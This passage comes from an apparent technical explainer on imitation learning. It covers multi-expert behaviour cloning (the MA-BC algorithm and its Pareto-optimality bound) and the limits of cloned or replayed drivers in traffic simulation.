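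The clone matches the average occupancy measure of the two drivers, so it earns exactly the average of their returns on each objective, and its value gap relative to the pooled demonstrator is zero. There is a gap, however, when the clone is judged by each driver's own aim, because the first driver now saves time on only half of all trips. A value guarantee for a mixed population can therefore hold even when the clone serves no one in it well.

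Cloning each person separately avoids this problem but wastes data, because people with different aims often act alike. A driver in a hurry and one who wants to save fuel both stop at red lights. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, MA-BC, finds states where two experts chose differently in the log. It then trains a policy for each expert on that expert's own data plus everyone's data from the remaining states.

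With L experts, N examples in total and N_ℓ from expert ℓ, the resulting policy is within the following distance of Pareto-optimal:

C · (number of common states) / (e(1−γ)²N) + (number of disputed states) / (e(1−γ)²N_ℓ)

Common states are those where all the experts act alike. The concentrability coefficient C is large when expert ℓ often visits common states that are rare in the pooled data. Suppose 20 experts contribute equally, agree in 950 of 1,000 states and visit those states equally often, so that C = 1. With γ = 0.9, about 36,000 examples from each expert guarantee a distance of 0.1. By the same formula, learning an expert from its own data alone would take about 368,000 examples. If the other experts never visit some of the common states that expert ℓ visits, C rises to 20 and pooling no longer has an advantage.

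Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends on the same quantities, so no method that learns one policy per expert from a log can do much better in general. In three simulated environments with discrete states, MA-BC converged to a Pareto-optimal policy with fewer examples than cloning each expert separately, while cloning the pooled data never converged to one.

The main version requires knowing who produced each demonstration, although an appendix also covers unlabelled logs. The guarantee requires every demonstrator to be Pareto-optimal, so it doesn't extend to correcting biased demonstrations. The method also assumes that each expert's rewards don't depend on what the other experts do. This is false on a shared road, where a driver's travel time depends on how other drivers respond.

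### Responses missing from traffic data

Traffic simulators have to predict those responses. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) reports that popular simulators usually control the surrounding cars with simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. Researchers increasingly use imitation learning instead, often by training a model to copy drivers in recorded traffic and using copies of it to drive cars throughout the simulated road.

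Replay is reliable only while the automated vehicle being tested behaves like the one in the recording. Suppose a recorded car approaches a junction and the tested vehicle pulls out in front of it. In a replay, the recorded car continues at its original speed and hits the tested vehicle, although a real driver would probably brake. A cloned driver can react, but if nobody pulled out in the recordings, they don't show whether real drivers would brake, swerve or sound the horn.

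Rahmani and colleagues call this requirement "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the needs of traffic simulation that earlier surveys don't fully address. A model can predict recorded trajectories accurately and still fail it, as in the short-cut example. They also list stable long simulations and consistent interaction between different kinds of road user. Both matter here because one wrong reaction changes the situation that every other simulated driver responds to.

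Regret measured in a simulator depends on how the imitated drivers react. A tester who trains one car to exploit the others finds the most that car can gain against imitated drivers, which may differ from what it could gain against real ones. If the imitated drivers always brake for a car that pushes in, pushing in looks profitable even if real drivers would refuse to give way. If they never brake but real drivers would, the test misses a deviation that would work on real roads.
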